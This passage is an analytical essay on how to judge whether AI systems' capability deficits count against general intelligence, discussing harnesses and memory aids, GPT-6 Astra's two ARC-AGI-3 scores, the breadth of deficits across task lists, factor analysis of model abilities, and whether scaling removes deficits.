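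They suggest that a real long-term memory might itself be an added module, one that keeps adjusting the model's weights in response to experience, so they do not object to added parts as such. Their objection is that present aids only partly replace the missing ability, and researchers can test this claim. If a long context really is a contortion, a system that relies on it should do well on tasks that take an afternoon but badly on tasks that take a month. If it did equally well on both, there would be little reason to call its memory an illusion.

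Relying on an aid does not by itself make an ability illusory. People write shopping lists because they forget things, and with the lists they do buy the right groceries. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a test of long-term memory in which the user asks the system to recall their grocery list. A system could pass by reading a text file saved from an earlier conversation, and the grader would then have to decide whether the file counts as memory or as a substitute for it.

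### Model or system

Burnell and colleagues would count the file if it came built into the system. They define memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. Their reasons for testing whole systems are largely practical. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the model may not be separable from the parts around it. Even if researchers could test the model alone, the results would not show how the product performs in use. They add that the human brain also consists of connected systems with different functions.

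They admit that tools can spoil a test. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. As a minimum safeguard, they would give the human participants the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but the test still wouldn't measure historical knowledge, because everyone could look up the answers. Researchers therefore have to decide which tools to allow for each ability, such as allowing a calculator in a test of household budgeting but not in one of mental arithmetic.

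Some of the apparent conflict between the two groups arises because they are assessing different things. A model can lack long-term memory while a product built around it has some. Van Duijn and colleagues give a similar example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Language models coordinated badly at the game until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking, after which they played reasonably well. The product can therefore coordinate, although the model's weights alone are not enough. A critic who says that "the system" lacks an ability has to specify whether that means the model or the product.

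There must also be some limit on what counts as part of a system. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, showed why with ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a harness, released by the foundation, that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying the moves of human players. A model with this harness plays these games perfectly, but all the skill came from the human players. An aid that contains human solutions to the tasks therefore can't count towards the system's intelligence.

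### Notebooks and the extended mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the body. Suppose a man with a failing memory writes every address in a notebook and consults it as reliably as other people consult their memories. The notebook plays the same role for him that biological memory plays for them, so by Clark and Chalmers's reasoning it is part of his mind. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the notebook with the storage in a harness, which can keep logs of past conversations and retrieve them when relevant.

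The main objection is that a thing can be closely connected to a process without being part of it. Running shoes affect every step a runner takes, but they don't do the running. Likewise, the objector says, the notebook only holds marks, and remembering happens when the man reads and understands them. Defenders can reply that a single brain cell doesn't understand anything either, so a part can lack understanding and still belong to the mind.

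We can judge whether a deficit rules out general intelligence without first settling whether the notebook is part of the man's mind. Even if it isn't, he gets to his appointments, and nobody would deny him general intelligence for relying on it. It matters more that he decides what to write down, when to look it up and what to make of it. If an assistant handed him the right page at the right moment, the assistant would be supplying some of that judgment.

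A harness can resemble either the notebook or the assistant. In some systems the model writes and searches its own notes, while in others programmers write rules for what to save and when to retrieve it. The more the system relies on such rules, the weaker the evidence that the model can manage its own memory. The system as a whole may still have a usable memory, provided the rules work beyond the few situations the programmers had in mind.

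### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, one model took the ARC-AGI-3 test with two different harnesses. The test's games come without instructions, so a player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. If a typical successful human player needs h actions to finish a level and the AI system needs a, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, with the ratio capped at 1.15. A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%.

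The dispute about harnesses had begun in July, when OpenAI examined the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which writes out private reasoning before each move. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move and kept only a record of the moves with brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's researchers changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and continued from a summary when space ran out (compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. The researchers estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

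OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but its explanation is plausible, because a person who forgot the reason for each move after making it would also play badly.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's next flagship model on games not released to the public. ARC Prize tested the model with two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context management that the provider designed for its own model, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction.

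| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

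Defenders can infer that Astra was able to work out these games all along and that the Standard harness got in its way. The adapter contains no information about the games. It lets the model keep its own earlier thoughts, as ARC Prize's human testers naturally did. The effect of reasoning effort fits this interpretation. With the adapter it made little difference, whereas on the Standard harness the best setting scored more than three times as high as the worst. Perhaps extra thinking before each move matters most when the model has to work out the game again every time. (The Standard results do not rise steadily with effort, though, since no reasoning did better than a little.)

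Critics can point out that the Standard harness also supplies everything a player needs to solve the games. The model must decide what to write down, and choosing good notes is an ability too. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and Astra only partly solved them. A defender might answer that OpenAI trains its models to work with their reasoning retained, so Astra may have had little practice relying on notes. Even if that explains the deficit, Astra still has trouble working from notes.

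Both the model and the harness contributed to Astra's score of 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing that score with Sol's 7.8%, which was achieved on the official harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the official harness, so the harness accounts for the 37 points between its two results. But the title goes too far in denying the model any credit. Retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score to only 38.3%, so most of the gap between that and Astra's 99.9% presumably comes from the model, although Sol's 38.3% was on the public games.

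The choice of harness also affects the comparison with people. OpenAI's launch announcement quoted Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He based this on Astra using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, a figure from the adapter runs. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to give people and machines the same procedure, but the same rules can affect them differently. A rule against keeping anything except notes wouldn't hinder a person, because a harness can't erase her memory.

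ARC Prize does not claim that either score shows Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The result with the adapter shows that Astra can keep track of what it has learned during a game, but not that it would remember anything a month later.

### How to judge an aid

Whoever chose the aid may have done part of the thinking. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run computer code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs for combat and for the patrols' movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened. People had supplied the means to run code, but Astra worked out which programs it needed. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the joint work of model and tools. The results are still better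 evidence of Astra's ability than they would be if an engineer had studied the maze and written the programs.

It also matters whether an aid was built for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* warns against harnesses designed by people who have seen the games and harnesses that contain general strategies for games of this type. Either can raise the score without improving the system at anything else. Astra's context management does not seem to have been built for the test, because OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products, and The Next Web notes that they are documented features available to any developer.

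The most informative check is to try the aid on tasks its designer did not foresee. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The model could therefore read the screen and enter moves well enough to win the first game, but its failure on the second shows that the harness had supplied a strategy for some games rather than a general ability to find strategies.

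This check should matter more than who chose the aid. *ARC-AGI-3* describes general intelligence as the ability to handle problems a system was not specifically designed or trained for, and an aid that works on such problems contributes to that ability whoever designed it. Likewise, few people who benefit from writing helped invent it. Useful aids also tend to become parts of the model. Step-by-step reasoning began as an outside technique for prompting GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. If a verdict depended only on whether an aid was part of the model or the harness, it would have changed when OpenAI did this.

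A high score with an aid is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the aid was developed. Strands Agents, a maker of harness software, claims that its open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%. If the company never adjusted the harness to the benchmark's games and the result also held on private games, that would suggest that Claude Opus 5, a weaker model than Astra, also had the necessary competence. If the company tuned the harness on the games whose scores it reported, the result would mainly be evidence of the developers' skill.

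Finally, an aid that works on small tasks may become too expensive on large ones. Suppose that a system remembers its work by rereading the whole record at every step. If each of n steps adds k tokens to the record, the total reading comes to

k + 2k + … + nk = k · n(n + 1) / 2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the system rereads everything so far, ten steps require reading 55,000 tokens and 1,000 steps require about 500 million, which is roughly nine thousand times as much reading for a hundred times as many steps. If a summary of fixed length replaces the old material, the reading grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but the summary omits details that the system may later need.

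The calculation should also include human labour. A harness may be cheap to run, but if an engineer has to rewrite it for each new kind of task, its total cost rises with every new kind. If the system can't handle a new kind of task until the engineer has finished, much of its apparent generality comes from the engineer.

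## Breadth: how many tasks a deficit touches

If no aid removes a deficit, the next question is how many tasks depend on the missing ability. A system that can't count the letters in a word will do badly at crosswords and little else, while one that can't retain what it learned yesterday may do badly at most jobs.

The *gross breadth* of a deficit is the share of tasks that require the missing ability. Its *net breadth* is the share of tasks that the system fails now but would pass if it gained only that ability. Both are measured over a list of tasks, called the reference set, and can change when the list changes.

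### A worked example

In a hypothetical sample of 100 tasks from an office job, three require counting letters, for instance to fit a slogan into a box on a form. Another 40 require remembering lessons from earlier sessions, such as that a certain client hates phone calls. The system fails all 43, so the gross breadth of its deficit is 3% for letter counting and 40% for memory.

Now an engineer gives the system the ability to remember past sessions and changes nothing else. The system still fails 25 of the 40 tasks because they also require something else it lacks. It can now do the other 15, so the net breadth of the memory deficit is 15%.

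Suppose those 25 tasks also require long-range planning, and five more tasks require planning but not memory. Adding planning alone would let the system do five more tasks. Adding both memory and planning would let it do 15 + 5 + 25 = 45 more, although the two net breadths add up to only 20. A low net breadth can therefore mean that an ability matters little, or that the system's other faults hide the ability's importance. For example, a pocket calculator with a perfect memory of past sessions would still fail nearly every office task, but this doesn't show that office work can be done without memory.

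Gross breadth is the better guide to what general intelligence requires, because it doesn't depend on a system's other weaknesses. Net breadth is more useful to an engineer deciding what to repair first. A critic who cites the 40% shouldn't suggest that fixing memory alone would let the system do those 40 tasks.

### Which tasks to count

Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of list that researchers could use to profile a model: cognitive abilities, practical skills, and the things people use AI for. The choice of list also affects breadth, as these invented numbers show.

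| Reference set of 100 tasks | Demand letter counting | Demand memory between sessions | Gained by supplying memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tests | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Office job | 3 | 40 | 15 |
| Requests to a chatbot | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Gross and net breadth are equal in the first row because designers of cognitive tests try to isolate one ability at a time, as Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend. The two figures differ more for jobs, which mix abilities. Test designers also decide how many questions each ability gets. Hendrycks and colleagues gave ten abilities equal weight, so memory storage makes up a tenth of their score. They did not find that a tenth of what people do depends on it.

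Lists of practical skills are closer to daily life than cognitive categories are, but they are long and they change. Morris and colleagues mention an American database with 232 work activities and a European one with about 14,000 skills, and they expect such lists to shift as employers adopt AI. Cognitive categories are fewer and more stable, but researchers still have to show that a model that scores well on them will do well at practical tasks.

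Records of what users ask for have a different bias. They will tend to understate a chatbot's worst deficits, because people soon learn what it can't do and stop asking. Even within a single job, how broad a deficit looks depends on how one divides the work. Looking after a client for a year could count as one task that demands memory or as 300 emails, most of which don't.

No list of tasks is neutral, so a critic who argues that a deficit affects many tasks should try more than one list. A deficit that affects many cognitive tests, many jobs and many household tasks is much better evidence against general intelligence than one that is broad only on the critic's own list.

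### Rating what tasks demand

Counting the tasks that demand an ability requires examining the tasks themselves. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides instructions for rating tasks on 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, everyday knowledge and understanding other minds. Ratings run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three sample questions for each level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look. The paper suggests that this puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

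Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with ratings that five people had agreed on. They then gave the questions to 15 language models and estimated each model's level on each scale. A model's level is the demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. The largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, reached 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

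These numbers can be used to estimate both kinds of breadth, although Zhou and colleagues don't do so. They imagine a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, facing a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Only the second ability falls short, so raising it enough should let the system succeed. The task therefore counts towards the net breadth of that deficit. If the task's first demand were 3, the first ability would fall short too, and the task would count towards the gross breadth of both deficits but the net breadth of neither.

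To check that the ratings capture what makes questions hard, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical program to predict from the ratings alone which questions each model would answer correctly. When the program compared a question a model had answered correctly with one it had got wrong, it gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for kinds of task that were not in its training data and 75% for entirely new benchmarks.

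That is good evidence for the ratings as a whole, but it doesn't establish that each one measures the ability it names. The ratings for how unusual a question is, how long it takes, and how hard it is to guess reached 74% by themselves, though these three have little to do with any particular ability. A model may fail a page of ten easy sums only because it had ten chances to make a mistake. Counting that page as requiring advanced arithmetic would overstate how many tasks a weakness in arithmetic affects.

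The questions are a poor reference set for some deficits. Most of the benchmarks don't require understanding other minds, but this reflects the choices of the people who build benchmarks more than the importance of the ability. None of the 18 scales covers keeping information from one session to the next, so the method cannot yet measure the breadth of a memory deficit.

Zhou and colleagues also made a shorter test by dropping most of the questions that made the same demands as others. The models' estimated abilities hardly changed, but the breadth figures might change a lot, because breadth depends on how often a demand occurs. The same caution applies to *Scales++* (2025), which reuses 16 of the scales to choose small sets of benchmark questions. Such a set can be excellent for testing models efficiently, but it may not be a fair sample of what people do.

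### Abilities that rise and fall together

Ratings require someone to decide in advance which abilities to look for. Factor analysis starts from test scores instead. It is the method behind the list of human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use. If models that do well on one task also tend to do well on several others, the analyst infers that a hidden factor affects performance on all of those tasks. A factor linked to many tasks looks like a broad ability.

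In an early study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 82% of the variation in scores. The three-factor model fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index for which psychologists usually want at least 0.90. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, sorted the tasks into broadly similar groups.

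The factor names are also open to question, because two tests of deduction were only weakly linked to the "reasoning" factor, while two tests of bias were among the most strongly linked to it.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac sorted tests from a public leaderboard by the human ability each seemed to measure. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they found two factors. One was a general factor strongly linked to every test, and the other combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. Model size explained 25% of the differences between models on the general factor.

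One group found three factors and the other found two. Zhou and colleagues regard such instability as a basic weakness of the method when applied to AI. Samples of people stay much the same from year to year, but developers keep releasing new kinds of model, and each addition can change the factors.

### Why correlation is not dependence

Even a stable factor would not show that one ability depends on another. Children with larger shoes tend to read better, but only because shoe size and reading scores both rise with age. For language models, training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training) may be a similar common cause. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac, along with Ren and colleagues (2024), as finding that many abilities correlate strongly with compute. If scores on two tasks each had a correlation of 0.75 with compute and nothing else linked them, they would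 correlate with each other at 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56, which matches the average correlation that Burnell and colleagues found in 2023.

Their data allow a rough check, with model size in place of compute. The comprehension and reasoning factors correlate with each other at 0.51, and with the logarithm of model size at 0.70 and 0.51. The correlation that remains when size is held constant is

(0.51 − 0.70 × 0.51) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.51²)) ≈ 0.25

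With only 29 models, a correlation that small could easily be chance.

Model size explained only a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Compute may explain some of the rest, because developers can train models of equal size on very different amounts of text. But Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at plain text prediction, and a single underlying quantity such as compute could not easily produce these opposite effects.

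The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that when two skills go together in people, an AI system can have one without the other. This is consistent with the correlation of 0.56, which compares models with one another. A model can outperform other models at both algebra and arithmetic and still solve a hard equation while getting an easy sum wrong. The essay adds that tests designed for people rely on the assumption that nobody taking them has memorised large parts of the internet. A model may answer from memory a question that a person has to reason through, so a low score on it may predict different failures in a model than in a person.

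The biggest problem for critics is that factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If every model in a study scores 0 on an ability, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did on long-term memory storage, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. Similarly, a survey of healthy people at sea level wouldn't show that thinking depends on oxygen, because they all have enough of it.

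### Supplying or removing an ability

To find out which tasks depend on an ability, researchers have to change only that ability. They can supply it to a system that lacks it and count the newly passed tasks, which gives the net breadth. They can also remove it from a system that has every other ability and count the new failures, which gives the gross breadth minus any tasks the system can still do another way.

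ARC Prize came close to testing the removal of an ability when it ran GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning. At maximum effort, the model scored about 36 points lower without it. This drop applies only to the games tested, and it doesn't measure the share of tasks affected because the score rewards playing in few moves. But it does show that losing the earlier reasoning affected performance, which a correlation couldn't show.

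In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested openly available models with up to 27 billion weights on 1,040 questions about planning, such as whether an action is possible in a given situation or whether a situation could ever come about. Some runs allowed written reasoning. Others gave the model an aid, a harness in which it kept files of situations still to explore, situations already explored, dead ends and possible answers. For seven of the eight models that could operate the harness, the files did not improve overall accuracy over written reasoning.

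Having nowhere to record the search was therefore probably not the main obstacle for those models. But the experiment doesn't show how they would do if they were better at planning, because a model with a set of files still has to work out which possibilities are worth exploring. Any attempt to measure net breadth with an aid has the same problem. The gain will be too small if the aid supplies only part of the missing ability, and too large if it also does other parts of the task.

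### Bottlenecks and compensation

A deficit affects more tasks if other abilities can't make up for it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its horsepower. They think long-term memory storage is perhaps the most important bottleneck, because a system without it has to relearn the context in every interaction.

Google DeepMind's Burnell and colleagues hypothesize, more modestly, that a system with a significant weakness in any of their ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. "Some" might mean two tasks in a hundred, so one can accept this hypothesis and still call the weakness narrow. They also think parts of human cognition probably won't matter for machines.

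The opposing view is that strengths compensate for weaknesses. An experienced mechanic recognises a fault that a novice has to work out, so a mechanic who knows enough can get by with less reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues distrust such workarounds in AI systems and test for specific abilities partly because a system might solve more general tasks by compensating. Testing this way is a sensible way to find out whether an ability is present, but a zero on a test designed to exclude workarounds doesn't show that the system will fail at ordinary tasks, where it can use them.

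The two views predict different success rates for a task that draws on two abilities. Let x₁ and x₂ be the margins by which a system's abilities exceed the task's demands. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts a margin into a probability of success. If the abilities compensate for each other, the system succeeds with probability σ(x₁ + x₂). If the task needs both, the probability is σ(x₁) · σ(x₂). A system that is 4 above the demand on one ability and 4 below it on the other has a 50% chance of success if the abilities compensate and a 2% chance if the task needs both.

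Huang and colleagues fitted both kinds of rule to their planning results. A rule that requires two abilities gave the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. One ability concerns single actions and their immediate effects, and the other concerns what a series of actions could eventually bring about. This rule correctly predicted 86.1% of the answers held back from fitting, compared with 84.7% for both a rule with one ability and a rule with two abilities that can compensate for each other. Huang and colleagues conclude that strength in one ability can't fully offset weakness in the other.

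The comparison is only weak evidence against compensation, because the study's compensating rule adds the two abilities in the same way for every question. That sum is a single number, so the rule amounts to the single-ability rule and was bound to do about equally well. A fairer compensating rule would have let some questions depend more on one ability and some more on the other. The study is still some evidence that planning involves more than one ability.

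Zhou and colleagues used their much broader set of questions to test a range of rules for combining each model's margins into one prediction, all from the family of means that Fourati applied to AGI scores. The ordinary average ranked a success above a failure 74.1% of the time. The geometric mean, which lets strengths compensate less for weaknesses, did so 73.8% of the time, and a rule between the two did best, at 75.7%. The differences are small, but they suggest that strengths make up for weaknesses to some extent.

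How far other abilities can make up for a missing one must also depend on the task. A system that has forgotten a formula may be able to derive it. But if it has forgotten which of two dates a client chose, it can't recover the answer by reasoning and has to ask again or find a record.

### From breadth to a requirement

If generality is the range of tasks a system can do, an ability contributes to generality through the tasks that depend on it. The number of tasks a missing ability affects is therefore evidence about whether general intelligence requires that ability.

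A critic might object that a narrow failure can be a sign of a deeper deficit. A system that miscounts letters, for example, may not grasp what a word is. In that case the deeper deficit is the one that matters, and the critic should say what it is and show how many tasks it affects. The critic can't establish this from only the three tasks in a hundred that involve counting letters.

Great breadth isn't sufficient either. A brilliant engineer who moves to a country where she doesn't speak the language will fail at most jobs there, and since she has nearly everything else she needs, the net breadth of her deficit is enormous. But she is no less intelligent than she was before she moved. An AI system without permission to open anyone's email would likewise fail at much of office work, whatever its abilities. In both cases, the breadth of the deficit shows how useful the person or system is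 in a particular setting.

A system can also be useful without being general. Morris and colleagues suggest that systems with very uneven abilities could transform society long before any system is broadly competent. They also think that some minimum of memory or planning is probably necessary for a large effect, even in a system that is excellent at mathematics. That would be a reason to repair those abilities first, but the minimum for a large effect on society need not be a minimum for general intelligence, since most people have general intelligence without having such an effect.

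A broad deficit counts more heavily against generality if it causes failures on very different kinds of task and the system has no way around them. The engineer who doesn't speak the language can hire an interpreter, work from drawings, or spend a year learning it. A system with no comparable options would keep failing at the same wide range of tasks until someone else fixed it.

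## Persistence under scaling: will the deficit shrink as systems grow?

Developers have removed many deficits without targeting them, by training larger networks on more text. Whether further scaling will remove a current deficit depends partly on what developers scale up.

### What grows

A developer can scale up a network by adding weights or by training it on more text. Both increase training compute, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token of text. A network with 13 billion weights therefore needs about 1.6 × 10²³ operations to train on two trillion tokens, and ten times as many to train on twenty trillion.

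Developers can also extend reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. After training, they can let the model compute for longer before it answers.

A deficit can persist under one kind of scaling and shrink under another, so the claim that scaling won't fix it is incomplete unless it specifies what is being scaled. A model whose training text ends before an election can't name the winner. More weights or thinking time won't change that, but newer text will. A model that knows the rules of algebra but still makes mistakes probably needs practice, or time to check its work, more than it needs additional text.

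Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, derives a limit on what extra computation at the time of use can achieve. Suppose two clients send the same one-line request. One wants a phone call and the other hates phone calls, but nothing in the system's input distinguishes them. The system has to treat them alike, so if they write equally often, it will be right at most half the time, however long it thinks. Looking up the client's record removes the limit because it adds information. Scores on the third ARC-AGI test typically level off as thinking time increases, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. This shows that more thinking has stopped helping, but better training or more information might still help.

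### Curves and ceilings

As training compute grows, test scores often follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly, then quickly, then level off below a ceiling. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, describe this shape with the formula

score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

where z is the logarithm of training compute to base 10, so z goes up by one whenever compute grows tenfold. The score starts near y₀, which might be what guessing earns, and can gain at most L, so the ceiling is y₀ + L. The constants a and b set where the rise happens and how steep it is.

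Take an invented system that scores 40% on each of two tasks. The first task has a ceiling of 95% and the second a ceiling of 45%. Ten times the compute would lift the first score to 80% and the second to 44%. With y₀ at zero, those figures fix both curves:

| Training compute | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of today's | 9% | 27% |
| Today's | 40% | 40% |
| Ten times today's | 80% | 44% |
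| A hundred times today's | 93% | 45% |

Today's scores alone aren't enough to tell the two tasks apart, and neither is adding one earlier score. The second task's rise from 27% to 40% fits a ceiling of 45%, but it fits a ceiling of 95% with a gentler slope equally well. The next tenfold increase would raise the score to 44% under the first ceiling and 55% under the second. Even with y₀ fixed, the curve has three unknown constants, so estimating the ceiling takes at least three scores. Because real scores are noisy, a reliable estimate takes many more.

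A ceiling also applies only to the input that developers increase. If they add compute but keep the same training method, the second score will stop at 45%. A new method might have a higher ceiling.

### Ceilings that moved

Zhang and colleagues fitted such curves to thousands of openly available models from 2022 to 2026. To learn what developers can attain with a given amount of compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each amount. Then they checked whether more than 2% of later models exceeded the curve. On four of the six tests, the share stayed within two percentage points of 2%, so curves fitted to older models also described newer ones. The main exception was a set of hard competition mathematics problems, where the newer models did better than the old curve predicted.

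For models with 13 billion weights, the estimated attainable score on the mathematics problems rose from 3% at the start of the period to 94% at the end, so 3% was evidently not a limit for networks of that size. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the estimate rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead.

Better methods may not explain all of the improvement, however, because developers can also train a network of the same size on far more text, which takes more compute. When Zhang and colleagues tested newly released models, the mathematics curve had risen mainly at the high-compute end, with little sign of improvement among models trained with less compute.

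They also compared fully trained models with ones that had finished only the first stage of training, text prediction. The partly trained models came close to the attainable score on the knowledge exam but fell well short of it on mathematics and following instructions. Closing gaps in knowledge thus seems to depend mostly on model size and training text, while improving at mathematics seems to depend mostly on later training. A forecast based only on network growth would have been too pessimistic about mathematics.

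Some differences between models may not depend on compute at all. In one analysis, three statistical factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores across the tests, and only one of them rose clearly with compute. This is a reason not to assume that every weakness shrinks when the average score goes up, though it doesn't identify any ability that more compute can't produce.

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, reports a much firmer ceiling. Accuracy on four-option multiple-choice mathematics questions stayed at 19–20% at every model size, while accuracy in plain arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31% over the same range. Larger models also assigned steadily higher probabilities to the correct text, even on the questions where accuracy was flat. Marín concludes that, for these models, going beyond one or two billion weights brings little benefit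 on tasks that depend on knowledge.

Marín's results depend heavily on the choice of models. In January 2024, Marín tested only OPT and Pythia, two early families of open models with between 70 million and 30 billion weights. They scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so their answers may have followed a pattern, such as favouring one letter, which could hide small gains in knowledge. In a second experiment, which apparently used very few questions, two of the same models scored 50% and 44% before Marín altered them. Marín limits the conclusion to the models tested and says it doesn't show that the whole approach fails. Models with 13 billion weights later reached 94% on competition mathematics, which supports that caution.

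### When larger models do worse

A deficit that grew as models got larger would be stronger evidence that scaling won't fix it. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, identified 11, many of which relied on distractors or misleading patterns. When other researchers later tested still larger models, scores on several of these tasks rose again, so a forecast based on the earlier decline would have been wrong.

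Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found a similar effect in ordinary benchmarks. Hakim gave 1,485 questions on mathematics, science, reading and common sense to 31 models, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights. On 115 of the questions, small models outscored large ones by an average of 28 percentage points.

Hakim suspected that the large models were spoiling good answers by elaborating too much. In a second experiment, seven models answered the same 115 questions with an instruction to be brief, using fewer than 50 words for a mathematics solution and fewer than 10 for a reading answer. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. On the mathematics and science questions, the large models overtook the small ones.

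Wordiness looks like an auxiliary factor in these cases, because the large models could often find the answer but failed to deliver it. But Hakim goes too far in saying the reversals prove that large models have superior hidden abilities. The reversals come from 13 mathematics questions and 11 science questions. Hakim had also selected all 115 questions because the large models did badly on them, so almost any change of instruction would probably have raised those models' scores somewhat. The instruction didn't close the gap on the reading questions. To rule out the selection effect, one could choose the questions with one group of models and try the instruction on another.

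### ARC-AGI, 2025 to 2026

The ARC-AGI series is the best-known recent case of a shrinking deficit. The first two versions are visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The third is made up of the games without instructions that ARC Prize used to test GPT-6 Astra.

Morris and colleagues report that Google's Gemini rose from 41% to 75% on the first version in a single model generation, passing the human average of 64%.

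The second version of ARC-AGI was much harder than the first for the models of early 2025. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, o3 reached 53% on the first version at medium effort but no more than 3% on the second. AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2* lists 8.6% for Claude Opus 4, dated May 2025, and 9.9% for GPT-5 in August. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes as competitive with the previous leaders.

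Scores on the third version rose faster still. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The best score in the first reports was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. A revised edition of *ARC-AGI-3* put Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Then GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the Standard harness.

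Part of this steep rise comes from the scoring rule, which squares the ratio of human moves to machine moves and so gives little credit for inefficient play. ARC Prize also noticed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. A moderate improvement in understanding can therefore raise a game's score from near zero to near the maximum.

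### Scale, new methods or practice

These scores don't show what size alone would have achieved, because each new model differed from the last in several ways. Anthropic has not explained how Opus 5 gained so much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* names specially labelled data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes, and adds that independent tests suggest narrower gains.

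Systems also improved in ways that did not depend on size. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes tiny networks, with 7 million weights and no training before the puzzles, that achieved competitive results. The most important technique of 2025 was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution to a puzzle, gets feedback and revises the solution repeatedly. A developer could add such a loop without enlarging the model.

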